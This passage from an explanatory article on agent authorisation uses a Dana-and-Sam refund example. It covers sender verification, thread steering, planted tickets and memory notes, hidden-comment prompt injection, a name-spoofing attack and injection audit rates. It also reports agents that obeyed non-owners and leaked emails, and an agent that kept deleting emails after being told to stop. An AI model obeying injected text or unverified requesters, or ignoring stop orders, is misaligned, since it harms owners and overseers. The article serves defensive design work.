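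The researchers also found that a stranger could hide instructions in an issue. An owner reading the issue on GitHub would see nothing odd, but the model would receive the full text. The assistant was open to the public and posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository first.

Besides causing a bad repair, a malicious issue could let someone who was only able to post issues in one project reach code from others. The assistant had a tool that ran only a limited set of commands, but the researchers found that some of these could start forbidden ones. They used this to take control of the assistant's environment, which had access to storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

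The product's developers told the researchers that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because owners can't consent to instructions they can't see. Even if every word were visible, the tag could not have authorised the assistant to open other customers' code, because the owner of one repository has no right to read it.

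The test shows that a stranger's text can direct the assistant's run even when a trusted person has to start it. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, since the researchers give no success rates and ran the assistant on openly available models from 2025, in a copy of the product set up for testing. They also had the product's source code, though they believe a determined attacker could have learned similar things from outside.

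### What each trigger proves about the sender

How well a system can verify a sender's identity depends greatly on how the request arrives. In the table, "outsider" means a person without an employee account.

| Trigger | What proves who sent it | What an outsider can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The sender's login to the chat service | Usually nothing, unless the company admits guests or accepts outside messages |
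| Mention in a channel | The sender's login to the chat service | The agent, if a channel includes guests or another company and an administrator allows the agent to answer there |
| Reply in an active thread | The login of the person who replies, who may not have started the run | A run already under way, under the same conditions as for a mention |
| Email | At most, that the message came from a server the sender's domain authorises | Any address that the agent reads |
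| Ticket | The author's login, or only the name and address typed into a form | The agent, if the company takes tickets from the public |
| Webhook | A token or signature that belongs to the sending system | Whatever events an outsider can cause in that system |
| Bot's post | The bot's own identity | Whatever source the bot copies its text from |
| Code-repository event | An account on the code-hosting service | On public projects, usually issues, comments and pull requests |

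Email gives the weakest proof of who sent a message, because a sender can type any name and address into the "From" line. Mail servers can verify a signature that the sender's domain adds and check that the domain matches the visible address. Passing both checks shows that the message left a server the company authorises, but not that Dana wrote it, because an attacker who had taken over her mailbox would also pass.

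Suppose Dana lets her agent read the inbox for customer emails about refunds. Omar, a customer with no account at the company, can now start a run by sending an email. The company wants customers to be able to do this, but Omar's run has Dana's 5,000-dollar limit, which nobody meant to make available to every customer.

Restricting the mailbox to known senders would not be enough, because a trusted person can pass on someone else's words. Dana might forward Omar's email to the agent and ask for a summary. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, warns that emails, documents and web pages can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the assistant.

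A ticket may look more trustworthy because it sits inside the company's own software. If Sam writes one while logged in, the ticket system records his account. But companies often let customers open tickets by email or through a public form, and those tickets go into the same queue. An agent that assumes employees wrote every ticket in the queue will treat Omar's ticket like Sam's.

For a webhook, the receiving system usually checks a secret that it shares with the sending system. In a common method, the sender adds a signature to each message:

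```
signature = HMAC(secret, message)
```

- `message` is the content of the webhook.
- `secret` is a key that only the two systems have.
- `HMAC` is a standard function that combines them into a short code, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key.

The receiver recalculates the message's signature using the shared secret. If the two signatures match, the message came from a system with the secret and nobody changed it on the way. The signature doesn't identify the person whose action caused the event.

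Another program can start OpenAI's workspace agents with a call that carries an access token instead of a signature. OpenAI's suggested uses include processing vendor requests and replying to people who ask about buying a product. In both cases, text from outsiders reaches the agent under the company's own token. The same can happen with monitoring alerts, which Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* proposes as a trigger. An alert about a website failure may quote what a visitor typed, so a call with a valid token can deliver a stranger's text.

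A secret address is even weaker proof. Eykholt and colleagues' second penetration test examined a platform for building agents, where people could reach a published agent through a randomly generated public address. Anyone who obtains such an address can start the agent if nothing else protects it.

### Starting a run and steering one

Permission to start a run is different from permission to steer one already under way. An agent may carefully check the person who starts a task and then take directions from someone it never checked.

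In Claude Tag, nearly the same people can start a task and steer it. By default, anyone in a channel where an administrator or member has added Claude can start a task by mentioning it. According to Anthropic, anyone in the channel can then steer the task by replying in its thread, without mentioning Claude again. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks for a summary of product launch preparations, and a colleague has Claude add price quotes.

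Suppose Dana asks Claude for a 90-dollar refund in the support channel, and Sam replies that it should be 900. Claude uses the same account for everyone in the channel, so Sam gains no access by redirecting Dana's task that he wouldn't have by starting his own. But a thread that began with Dana's request for 90 dollars may now end in a refund of 900.

The visible thread may also leave out what changed the task. Anthropic says that if Sam deletes his reply, Claude gets no notification and keeps the version it has already read. The session's transcript still contains the reply, but colleagues who read the thread in Slack won't see it. When someone edits a message, Claude receives a note with the old and new wording, but the edit can't start a new task, even if it adds "@Claude".

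Claude can also start work without being mentioned. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes an engineer who posts a theory about a fault and a colleague who posts the evidence for it. Claude notices both messages, opens a thread and starts to investigate, although neither person has asked it to. People may therefore trigger Claude without knowing it. If Sam complains in the support channel that a customer is still waiting for 900 dollars, Claude might treat that as a task. Administrators can turn off automatic responses in a channel, and Claude then replies only to mentions and in threads it has already joined.

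People outside a channel can influence a run in it too. A member can ask Claude to follow another public channel, and Anthropic says that Claude reads new messages there and acts in the conversation where the member asked. If Dana asks Claude in the private finance channel to watch the support channel for refund problems, Sam's messages in the support channel reach a run with access to the 5,000-dollar account, even if he was never invited to the finance channel. Claude also follows threads that it starts in other channels at someone's request, so replies there reach the original task. Anthropic blocks both routes while the original conversation includes guests or people from another company.

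People can steer an agent in the same way through a code repository. When a pull request starts a Claude Code routine, later comments on it go into the same session, so a team that checks who opened the pull request would also need to consider who can comment on it.

#### How administrators narrow access to Claude Tag

If an administrator has limited Claude by role and Sam's role excludes him, he gets a private refusal when he mentions Claude. His replies in other people's threads still reach Claude, and Anthropic says they are marked as coming from someone who can't use it. Claude may read them as context but doesn't act on them.

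The role limit is easy to set up incorrectly. It has no effect until an administrator turns on a separate switch, and the built-in roles always allow access. If Sam belongs to several groups, one role that allows Claude is enough to give him access.

Administrators can also turn Claude off everywhere and then allow it in selected channels, which keeps the support team's requests away from finance's account. They can block channels by name or disable direct messages.

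Anthropic's "Channel only" setting lets guests use a channel's own connections. Guests can start and steer tasks, but they can't approve Claude's requests for permission or stop a session. The setting also covers channels shared with another company, whose staff can use the same connections. Connections that an administrator attached before sharing the channel stay available afterwards, so Anthropic advises checking them before sharing. On the Team plan, the switch that limits Claude to the organisation's members doesn't always require people in shared channels to sign in, so administrators who want to keep outsiders from using Claude have to turn it off in those channels.

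OpenAI lets builders choose whether a workspace agent in Slack responds to every message in a channel or only to those that mention it. If Dana set the agent to respond to every message, any post in the support channel could start a run, including one that Sam wrote for his colleagues.

### Whether a bot's post can start Claude

A bot's post raises a separate problem, because the bot is a legitimate member of the channel but anyone may have written the text it posts. Many companies have bots that copy website form submissions or news feeds into Slack. If Claude accepted such posts as requests, a stranger could start a run without a Slack account.

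Tego AI (2026), a company that sells security software for agents, claimed in July that Claude responded to the typed characters "@Claude" alone in Slack, even in posts by bots. Slack normally stores a mention of a user or an app as a structured reference instead. In Tego AI's demonstration, a bot's messages had Claude fetch internal information, publish it in Slack and delete the original through the organisation's own connection.

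According to Tego AI's press release, Anthropic classed the report as "informative" and disputed that typed text or bot messages start sessions under the default configuration. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag*, which describes tests by another security company around the same time, supports Anthropic about bot messages. It reports that Slack marks posts by programs with the identity of the bot or app, and that Claude Tag ignored them.

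The two companies may have tested different configurations, or Anthropic may have changed the product between the tests. Another possibility is that Claude picked up the bot's post in Tego AI's demonstration as it would any unaddressed message in the channel. Neither company's account shows which explanation is right. Both companies sell security services.

By December, though, Anthropic stated in its documentation that Claude can reply to a post from an app, bot or workflow if the post includes "@Claude", and that the setting restricting who can use Claude applies only to messages people send themselves. Administrators therefore can't rely on role limits to control automated posts. If a Slack workflow reposts what people enter in a form, for example, Claude may answer the workflow without checking the role of whoever filled it in. The documentation doesn't prove Tego AI's claim about July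 or confirm that a bot could make Claude delete something.

Anthropic is stricter in channels shared with other companies, where Claude doesn't reply to automated posts. Claude still reads them as context, so an employee who replies to such a post and mentions Claude can bring a stranger's text into a run. Tego AI recommends using read-only connections where possible and keeping Claude out of channels that receive untrusted content, which makes sense whichever company was right about what happened in July.

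### When others write while Claude uses someone's personal connectors

Steering is more dangerous when Claude uses a member's personal connectors, because a colleague's reply could redirect a run that has that member's access. If Dana asks Claude in the support channel to make a refund with her own payment account, Sam could redirect the run by replying in the same thread.

Anthropic states flatly that Sam's own requests can't use Dana's connector. It says that replies trying to change Dana's task reach Claude as information, and that Claude is "designed to" take direction from her.

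Software outside the model can choose an account based on who asked, and the model can't override that choice. But whether a reply counts as information or as an instruction depends on how the model reads it. Anthropic makes the same kind of promise about web pages, pull request comments and Slack conversations that Claude reads during the task, and calls the danger prompt injection.

A person can also affect what the agent does by supplying information, without tricking the model. Suppose Dana writes, "Refund this customer for the damage Sam describes below", and Sam replies that it came to 900 dollars. Claude treats his figure as information, as Dana asked, and pays the refund from her account. If the damage was really 90 dollars, Sam has used her limit without giving Claude any instruction. Dana is partly responsible, since she told Claude to trust him.

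Reviewing results before Claude posts them protects Dana's private information, but Claude may already have made the refund by then. She can stop the task with a button that only she sees. If she saves her permission for future requests, Claude will start later tasks without asking her again, possibly including runs in which colleagues are already writing. Anthropic never lets scheduled work use personal connectors.

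The evidence for these protections comes from Anthropic's own documentation. Pluto Security ran its tests in July, before Claude could use personal connectors in shared channels, so those tests can't confirm the protections.

### Text that a later run acts on

An agent may save Sam's words and act on them days later, in a run that someone else started.

Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel, and Anthropic says that anyone in a channel can add to them or correct them by talking to Claude. Claude also saves facts on its own initiative. From public channels it can add to a set of workspace notes, which it reads in every channel, including private ones. A request could therefore travel as follows:

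1. In the public support channel, Sam tells Claude to remember that finance has approved refunds of up to 1,000 dollars for broken goods.
2. Claude saves this as a workspace note.
3. A week later, Dana asks Claude in the private finance channel to settle the open refund requests.
4. Claude reads the note and may treat it as company policy. The finance channel's account allows 5,000 dollars, so the payment system accepts a 900-dollar refund.

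As with Sam's planted ticket, a check on Dana would find nothing wrong. The system would have to trace the sentence about finance's approval to Sam and check whether he is allowed to set refund policy.

Pluto Security confirmed that notes can travel like this between public channels. One user saved a harmless fact in a public channel, and Claude repeated it word for word to a user in another channel who had never joined the first. Later, Claude volunteered the fact in reply to a question that didn't mention it. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one. One person's words can therefore reach another person's run, but the company did not test whether Claude would pay money because of them.

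Guests can also leave notes. Anthropic says that under the "Channel only" setting, Claude changes the channel's notes at a guest's request, though it can't read or save workspace notes while a guest is present. Once the last guest leaves, new conversations regain the channel's usual access, so Claude can read the guest's notes while it has more access than the guest had. Owners of the company's Claude organisation can inspect and delete notes, and it is sensible to do so after an outside project ends.

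Schedules delay a request more openly. Channel members can set up a routine that runs with the channel's connections, for example every morning. When Pluto Security tried this in July, one sentence from an ordinary member created a daily job without approval. Anthropic stated in June that anyone in the channel could edit or disable such routines. So if Dana sets up a morning refund run in a channel that Sam belongs to, he can change its instructions and wait for it to run. The routine would keep running if Dana left the company, but it would stop if someone removed her from the channel.

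Pluto Security also hid a request for a daily routine inside a ticket and asked Claude to summarise the ticket. Claude refused to create the routine because the request hadn't come from the person talking to it. But a routine that a member creates may still read outside text every time it runs. If Dana's routine reads new tickets each morning, every customer who wrote one overnight supplies part of its input.

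People who can edit the agent have the most direct way to influence later runs. OpenAI lets the owner of a workspace agent give colleagues permission to change its instructions and publish new versions, while some connected accounts still belong to the owner. Suppose Dana gives Sam this permission, and the agent still pays refunds with her account. Sam can rewrite the rule for when to pay, and the agent will follow it in every later run, whoever starts it. If Dana gives the permission to a group, people who join later also get it. She can use the agent's version history to review and restore earlier versions, but only after she notices a change.

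## Whether the model can be relied on to refuse

Dana could try to keep Sam to his limit without changing any credentials by adding a rule to the agent's instructions, the text that the platform gives the model at the start of every run: "Support staff may have refunds of up to 100 dollars. Refuse anything larger." The rule takes a minute to write and will often work. If Sam asks for 900 dollars, the model will probably refuse.

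The payment system's own check only compares two numbers:

```
if amount > limit[account]: refuse
```

Nothing Sam writes can change the account or its limit, and the same request gets the same answer every time. A model, by contrast, receives Dana's rule, Sam's message and any ticket it has opened as a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next, which could be a call to the refund tool or a refusal. Developers train models to favour the builder's instructions over the user's, which makes a refusal more likely, but the prediction still depends partly on what Sam wrote.

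The model may also lack the facts it needs to apply the rule. It has to know that Sam works in support. If the chat tool passes on his verified name and team, the model can use them. Otherwise it has only Sam's word, and he could write that he is covering for Dana this week. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose instructions named an owner, and notes that the models had nothing to check a claim of ownership against.

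A model can also lose an instruction during a run. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to check with her before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting emails and continued after she sent three messages telling it to stop. Yue thought her instruction had been lost in compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limit. VentureBeat, which reported her story, could not verify it.

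### A medical assistant with a rule in its instructions

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to test a rule of this kind. A patient called John Doe, who has patient number 1, logs in and chats with the assistant. The model can call a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. Quarkslab changed the instructions, the tool and John's message in turn:

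| Rule in the instructions | Check in the tool | What John sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | A request for another patient's history | The assistant shows him the record |
| Only the logged-in patient's records | None | The same request | The assistant refuses |
| Only the logged-in patient's records | None | A web page with a hidden instruction | The assistant shows him the record |
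| None | Compares the patient number with John's login | The web page with the hidden instruction | The tool refuses |

The web page described a diabetes study. A comment in its code, which a browser would not display, claimed that the study required the full history of patient 2. John both made the request and planted the text. The model refused when he asked openly, but he got the record by putting the same request in a file.

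Quarkslab's rule mentions "the currently logged-in patient", but the instructions Quarkslab published don't tell the model who that is. The corrected tool reads the patient number from John's login session, which he can't alter by writing to the assistant. Quarkslab also shows a shorter fix in which the tool no longer accepts a patient number and always returns the record of whoever is logged in, so the model can't request anyone else's.

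The demonstration is weak evidence of how often a rule fails. Quarkslab designed the application to be vulnerable, did not report the number of attempts, and used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. A newer model might have ignored the hidden comment. But if the check is in the tool, it doesn't matter which model the assistant uses.

### Agents that obey people other than their owner

Shapira and colleagues tested newer models in a setting closer to Dana's, in which several people can write to an agent that belongs to one of them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for anyone to use, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine on which it could run commands freely, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents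 misbehave.

Two agents, Doug and Mira, had the same owner. A researcher who was not their owner asked them to list and create files, transfer data and reveal file contents. They did most of it, although the work was of no use to their owner.

Another researcher wrote to Ash, an agent that also wasn't his. He said he was running out of time and asked for a list of all emails since the day before. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

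The agents refused some requests, but a different wording could get around the refusal. The researchers had put a made-up owner's bank account and social security number in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number, but when he asked for the emails themselves, it sent the text with the number in it. Another agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but gave away the owner's private email address in the same exchange.

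The two Claude agents also disagreed, although they ran on the same model and had the same owner. When a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later discussed the request in a shared channel, where Doug described it as an attempt to learn about their file systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying, which was a good outcome but came after it had already moved the file.

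In one attack, whether the agent Ash refused depended on how it identified the person asking. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name and, on his instructions, deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave him administrative access.

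Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which they consider a partial remedy that works only on Discord. This would help, but the model would still be the one comparing the sender's ID with the owner's. Ordinary software that receives the message from Discord could compare them before the message reaches the model.

Doug and Mira did better against a researcher who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both refused to believe him. They checked by messaging the owner's Discord account and were told it was genuine, but a thief who had taken over the account would have given the same answer.

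The study was designed to find failures, so it can't show how common they are. The researchers argue that a single working attack is enough to establish a vulnerability, which is fair for agents with access to someone's email. They describe the system as early-stage and put no restrictions on the agents' tools. The agents mostly had to judge for themselves what a non-owner should be given, so an explicit rule like Dana's might have worked better.

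### How often models attempt a forbidden action

Mellafe Zuvic's audit of agent software measured this problem in 27 models, though with planted text rather than open requests. While working on a task, each model read text containing an attacker's instruction, for example to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts. The instruction presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. The test counted an attempt when the model issued the forbidden call or produced a marker proving it had followed the attacker. The test environment blocked the forbidden actions.

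On average, the 12 cheaper models made the attempt in 60.3 percent of trials, and the 15 flagships, the developers' most capable models, did so in 18.9 percent. Rates varied widely within each group. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt every time. Among the flagships, glm-5.2 made it in 8.7 percent of trials and gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but Mellafe Zuvic notes that some flagships had high rates.

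The newest flagships are therefore much harder to mislead, but not all recent models are. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a cheaper model from the same generation as gemini-3.1-pro-preview, made the attempt in 98 percent of trials. Mellafe Zuvic suspects that companies use cheaper models to save money on agents that handle many requests, but he infers this from prices and doesn't know which models companies run. If he is right, an agent like Dana's, which answers support staff all day, is more likely to run on a model that fails this test.

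The wording of the attack also mattered. In separate runs, the audit compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as part of the task:

| Model | Attempt rate, crude instruction | Attempt rate, instruction presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 |

A builder who tried only crude attacks on gemma-3-12b-it would conclude that it always refuses.

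A low rate can also mean that the model was unable to carry out the attacker's instruction, which looks the same in this test as rejecting it. Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, made the attempt less often in Spanish when the instruction was disguised as part of the task (0.040) than when it was crude (0.240). In English, the rate rose from 0.320 for the crude version to 0.520 for the disguised one. The model may resist better in Spanish, but Mellafe Zuvic warns that it may instead have had trouble producing a correctly formatted call.

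One author wrote all the attacks in the paired runs, delivered them in one way and gave each model a single turn. The averages for the two groups have no confidence intervals. Most importantly for Dana, nobody in these tests openly asked for something they were not entitled to. A model might refuse Sam more reliably than it refused these attacks, because his request plainly conflicts with her rule, or less reliably, because he is a colleague with an ordinary reason for asking and his message does not look like an attack.

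### What agent frameworks check before they act

When a model attempts a forbidden action, the software around it could still stop the call. The main part of Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit examines whether three widely available packages do this by default. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are frameworks of ready-made code for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, lets agents use the services of the payment company Stripe.

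In LangChain, a call from the model normally goes through these steps:

1. The model produces the name of a tool and the values to use with it, such as a payment and an amount.
2. The framework looks up the name in its list of the agent's tools.
3. In most cases it verifies that the values have the right form, for example that the amount is a number.
4. It runs the tool.

The list in step 2 limits which tools the agent has. No step checks whether this agent may refund this amount to this customer. Developers can add functions that record each call, but their return values can't block the call. Developers can also require a person to approve the action, but they have to build that step themselves.

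LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model and doesn't treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit also lets developers set limits through a list of permitted actions and keys with restricted rights. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model chose. The audit covers only the public code, so it doesn't rule out further checks on Stripe's servers.

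Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated merchant system. He fixed the model's output in advance so that it always proposed sending payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code ran the call, and the simulated account changed. He then showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

He describes the packages' defaults as a design that leaves authorisation to the developer, and he doesn't claim that the packages are defective. That design is reasonable for a framework, since its authors can't know Sam's refund limit. A stricter framework could refuse to run any payment tool until the developer had supplied a rule for it. With the current defaults, if the developer supplies no rule, the agent pays whatever the model writes, up to the limit of its credential.

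### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. For each call it goes through five stages:

1. **Scope.** It refuses any tool that is missing from the operator's policy.
2. **Authorisation.** It refuses restricted values that are not on an approved list, such as an unknown payout account.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
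4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, an action that changes something must come with an idempotency key, a code that stops the same action from running twice.
5. **Default deny.** It allows only calls that have passed every stage, and it refuses if the check itself produces an error.

No model takes part in the decision. The policy must also come from the operator and never from anything a model wrote, because an attacker who misled the model might otherwise change the policy too.

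In the tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks, which included altered tool names, look-alike characters and odd amounts. The tests exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which refused amounts greater than the ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") is never greater than anything, so it passed. The current version requires the amount to lie within the allowed range, which excludes NaN.

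Mellafe Zuvic then let another model, GLM-5.2, attack the program for 40 rounds and told it each time why ScopeGate had refused. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced legitimate calls, which went through. In a simulated payment service, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every one. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to show that it would rarely block legitimate calls in real use.

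The same person wrote the program and the 48 attacks, the automated attacker had a small budget, and all payments were simulated. Mellafe Zuvic says the results are limited to these tests, but they do support his main claim that code can enforce a fixed limit after the model has failed.

The published version of ScopeGate would not solve Dana's problem, however, because none of its checks depends on who made the request. It applies the same limit to Sam and Dana, so it has the drawback of a service account with a single limit. The operator would have to add a limit for each requester, based on a verified login, and decide whose permissions should count.

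This kind of gate also can't judge whether a permitted payment makes sense. When Dana's run reads Sam's planted ticket, the payment passes every check on her limit. A careful model might notice that finance's approval appears only in the ticket and ask Dana about it. In Pluto Security's test, Claude similarly refused to create a routine that a ticket had asked for. So Dana's rule is worth keeping in the instructions, as long as nothing depends on it alone.

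### Two incidents at Meta

Commentators have applied the term "confused deputy" to two incidents at Meta in 2026. VentureBeat uses it for one in March, though it fits poorly. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without permission. Another employee followed its advice, and for almost two hours employees could reach company and user data they were not authorised to see.

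Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level and said that no user data had been misused. In this account, the agent gave bad advice and an employee acted on it, but nobody got the agent to use access that they lacked themselves. VentureBeat acknowledges that no detailed forensic account of the incident is public, so the agent may have played a larger part than reported.

The other incident is much closer to Sam's refund. At the end of May, attackers took over Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian messages had briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. According to instructions for the attack that were circulating on Telegram, the assistant would add a new email address to someone else's account as part of an ordinary password reset.

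Meta explained the cause in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. The assistant, High Touch Support, helps people who can't get into their accounts, and they can ask it to have a reset link sent to their email address. According to the letter, the tool "functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate part of the code meant the system failed to verify that the address belonged to the account, so it sent the link to whatever address the person had given. An attacker who followed the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

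SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that Meta counted 20,225 potentially affected people. These people had no two-factor authentication, their passwords had been changed through the AI tool, and an intruder had probably entered their accounts. Meta said the true number could be lower because some of them may have reset their own passwords.

The incident meets Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy. The attackers had no right to reset these passwords, but the support system did, and it sent the link because they asked. Meta's distinction between the assistant and the faulty code is legally useful to the company because it moves the blame away from the AI tool. The incident still meets Gallo's conditions because the account owners had to rely on the system as a whole.

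The incident is weak evidence about whether models refuse, though. On Meta's account, the assistant broke no rule, because it wasn't responsible for verifying the address. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would presumably have sent the same links.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and stopped the attack. It says companies have long relied on employees' judgement for checks that nobody wrote into software, and that they lose those checks when an agent takes over the job. A support worker could plausibly have caught the attack on the Obama White House account, but for the thousands of less famous accounts, they might have seen nothing unusual about a person who said they had lost access to an old email address.

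Stack Overflow also doubts that a more capable model would have helped, and Meta's letter supports it on this point. The assistant needed to know whether an email address belonged to an account, which a database lookup can determine exactly. Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding links. Before relaunching it, the company promised to repair the check that compares the address with the account. Meta mentions no change to the model in the letter.

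## Deciding whether an action is allowed: whose permissions count

A check outside the model can refuse Sam's request for 900 dollars only if it has a specified limit to compare the amount with. ScopeGate, for example, uses one ceiling for everybody. A company that wants to treat Sam and Dana differently has to choose whose permissions count, and there are five main options.

Suppose Sam and Dana are both in the support channel, and the agent there uses an account with a limit of 5,000 dollars. Let `a` be the action "refund 900 dollars on this order", and let `P(x)` be the set of actions that x may perform alone. Each rule allows the action if its condition holds:

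```
Agent's permissions        a ∈ P(agent)
Requester's permissions    a ∈ P(requester)
Intersection               a ∈ P(agent) ∩ P(requester)
Least-privileged member    a ∈ P(agent) ∩ P(m_min)
Audience                   a ∈ P(agent) ∩ P(v₁) ∩ … ∩ P(vₖ)
```

- `requester` is the person whose message caused the action, here Sam.
- `m_min` is the channel's least-privileged member, whose permissions every other member also has.
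- `v₁` to `vₖ` are the people who will see the answer.

When a permission is an upper limit, ∩ means taking the smaller limit. For Sam and the agent, the intersection allows refunds of up to min(5,000, 100) = 100 dollars.

### The agent's permissions or the requester's

If only the agent's permissions count, the payment system compares 900 with 5,000 and pays. Dana's original design works this way, and so do Claude Tag's channel accounts. This blocks hardly any useful work, and the payment system already has the only number it needs. The rule suits an agent that tells any employee whether an order has shipped, because the company intends everyone to have that answer, but it doesn't suit refunds.

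If only the requester's permissions count, Sam gets a refusal and Dana gets her 900 dollars wherever she asks. The system must now identify who is asking. PromptQL's *How to Set Up a Slack AI Bot With Per-User Access*, a guide by a software vendor, describes how to do this in Slack. Someone has to match each Slack user to their entry in the company's central staff directory, usually by work email address. Each person then authorises the bot once for every system it reads. PromptQL advises giving unmatched users no access at all, since default access would let strangers in.

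This rule blocks everything the requester couldn't do without the agent, including the larger refunds Dana built her agent to issue. It also ignores any limit on the agent. Suppose Dana uses a company agent that is only supposed to look up orders. Her permissions alone would let it pay out 5,000 dollars, and a sentence planted in a ticket might get it to do so. If the agent's own permissions also counted, it couldn't pay anything.

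### Requiring both

The intersection rule adds that second limit. Sam's request for 900 dollars fails because of his own limit. Dana's succeeds, but she couldn't get 1,200 dollars through the agent's account if that account had a limit of 1,000.

The intersection rule also prevents a confused deputy, as Siu and colleagues formally define it. Their definition requires that the user lacks access to the target, and the rule never allows an action in that case. This guarantee holds only if the check has identified the right requester, so it doesn't cover the ticket that Sam plants for Dana's run.

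The rule again blocks useful work, such as larger refunds that the company has decided to let support staff make through the agent. It can also block harmless steps within a task. If Sam asks when a parcel left the warehouse, the agent may need to read a stock database in which Sam has no account. Sam has no permissions there, so the intersection is empty and the agent can't look up the date, even though nobody minds him knowing it.

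For every action, the check needs both the agent's and the requester's permissions, with the actual values. The simplest source for Sam's limit is the payment system, so the request sent there must include his identity.

#### Anthropic's announced check

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it planned to add the intersection rule to Claude Tag for organisations with complex clearance structures. Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed the action. Sam would then be refused even in the finance channel, where Claude's account can pay 5,000 dollars, while Dana would still get her refund there. Tenable, which had discussed the access model with Anthropic, expects the check to be an optional addition to channel accounts. It says companies will also be able to rely on the user's identity alone in a given channel.

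The check does not appear to have shipped by early December 2026, when Anthropic still stated in its documentation that everyone in a channel gets the same capability. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, do not list it. The 5 November entry mentions unspecified "additional access controls" for Enterprise plans, which could include a limited version, but the later documentation for Claude Tag does not describe one.

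This check is different from an older feature. Since May, Enterprise administrators have been able to choose which connectors, and which tools on those connectors, each custom role may use. That could keep a support role from using a refund tool at all, but it wouldn't allow an 80-dollar refund while blocking a 900-dollar one.

The missing information may be the requester's permissions in the connected systems. Claude's channel account identifies Claude to the payment system but doesn't show Sam's limit. According to Tenable, the product as it stood in July did not map the Slack user who wrote "@Claude" to what that user may access in the connected service.

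### The whole channel's permissions

The least-privileged member of the support channel is Sam, so this rule refuses 900 dollars to both him and Dana. It blocks more useful work than the intersection rule but has an advantage in shared threads. If Dana asks for 90 dollars and Sam replies that it should be 900, an intersection check has to identify the requester. If it treats Dana as the requester, Sam has used her limit. The least-privileged rule gives the same result whoever wrote the figure, as long as the writer belongs to the channel. Text from outsiders can still get in, but it can't move more than 100 dollars at a time.

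Administrators can apply the rule in advance by giving the agent's account a limit of 100 dollars. The check then needs no data when it decides, but administrators have to keep the limit up to date as members join. Applying the rule afresh each time would require the current list of members and each member's limit.

The chat service can supply the list but doesn't apply the rule. Slack's *A Code Channel Is Just a Channel*, a paper about channels that coding agents open for their tasks, explains that Slack provides the channel and the app model and leaves others to decide who may talk to the agent. The agent's maker or the customer therefore has to add any check on members' permissions.

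### Everyone who will see the answer

A request can pass the intersection rule and still reveal data to people who aren't allowed to see it, because the requester may not be the only one who reads the reply. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for proving identity online, raises this problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. For example, a chief financial officer might have an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, which cover salary data, so its answers can reveal salaries to channel members who don't have access to them.

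*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026), by an author at the identity company Okta, retells the scenario in Slack. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens the budget and salary files with the officer's access and replies in the channel, where everyone learns the chief executive's salary.

The intersection rule would already have refused the request in this version, because the analyst may not read the files. The audience problem appears on its own if the officer asks the question herself. The rule then allows the request, because both she and the agent may read the files, but the analyst still reads the answer.

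Under the audience rule, the agent may use only data that every reader of the answer could open. Kolhe wants the system to work this out before the agent fetches anything:

1. The system lists everyone who will see the reply.
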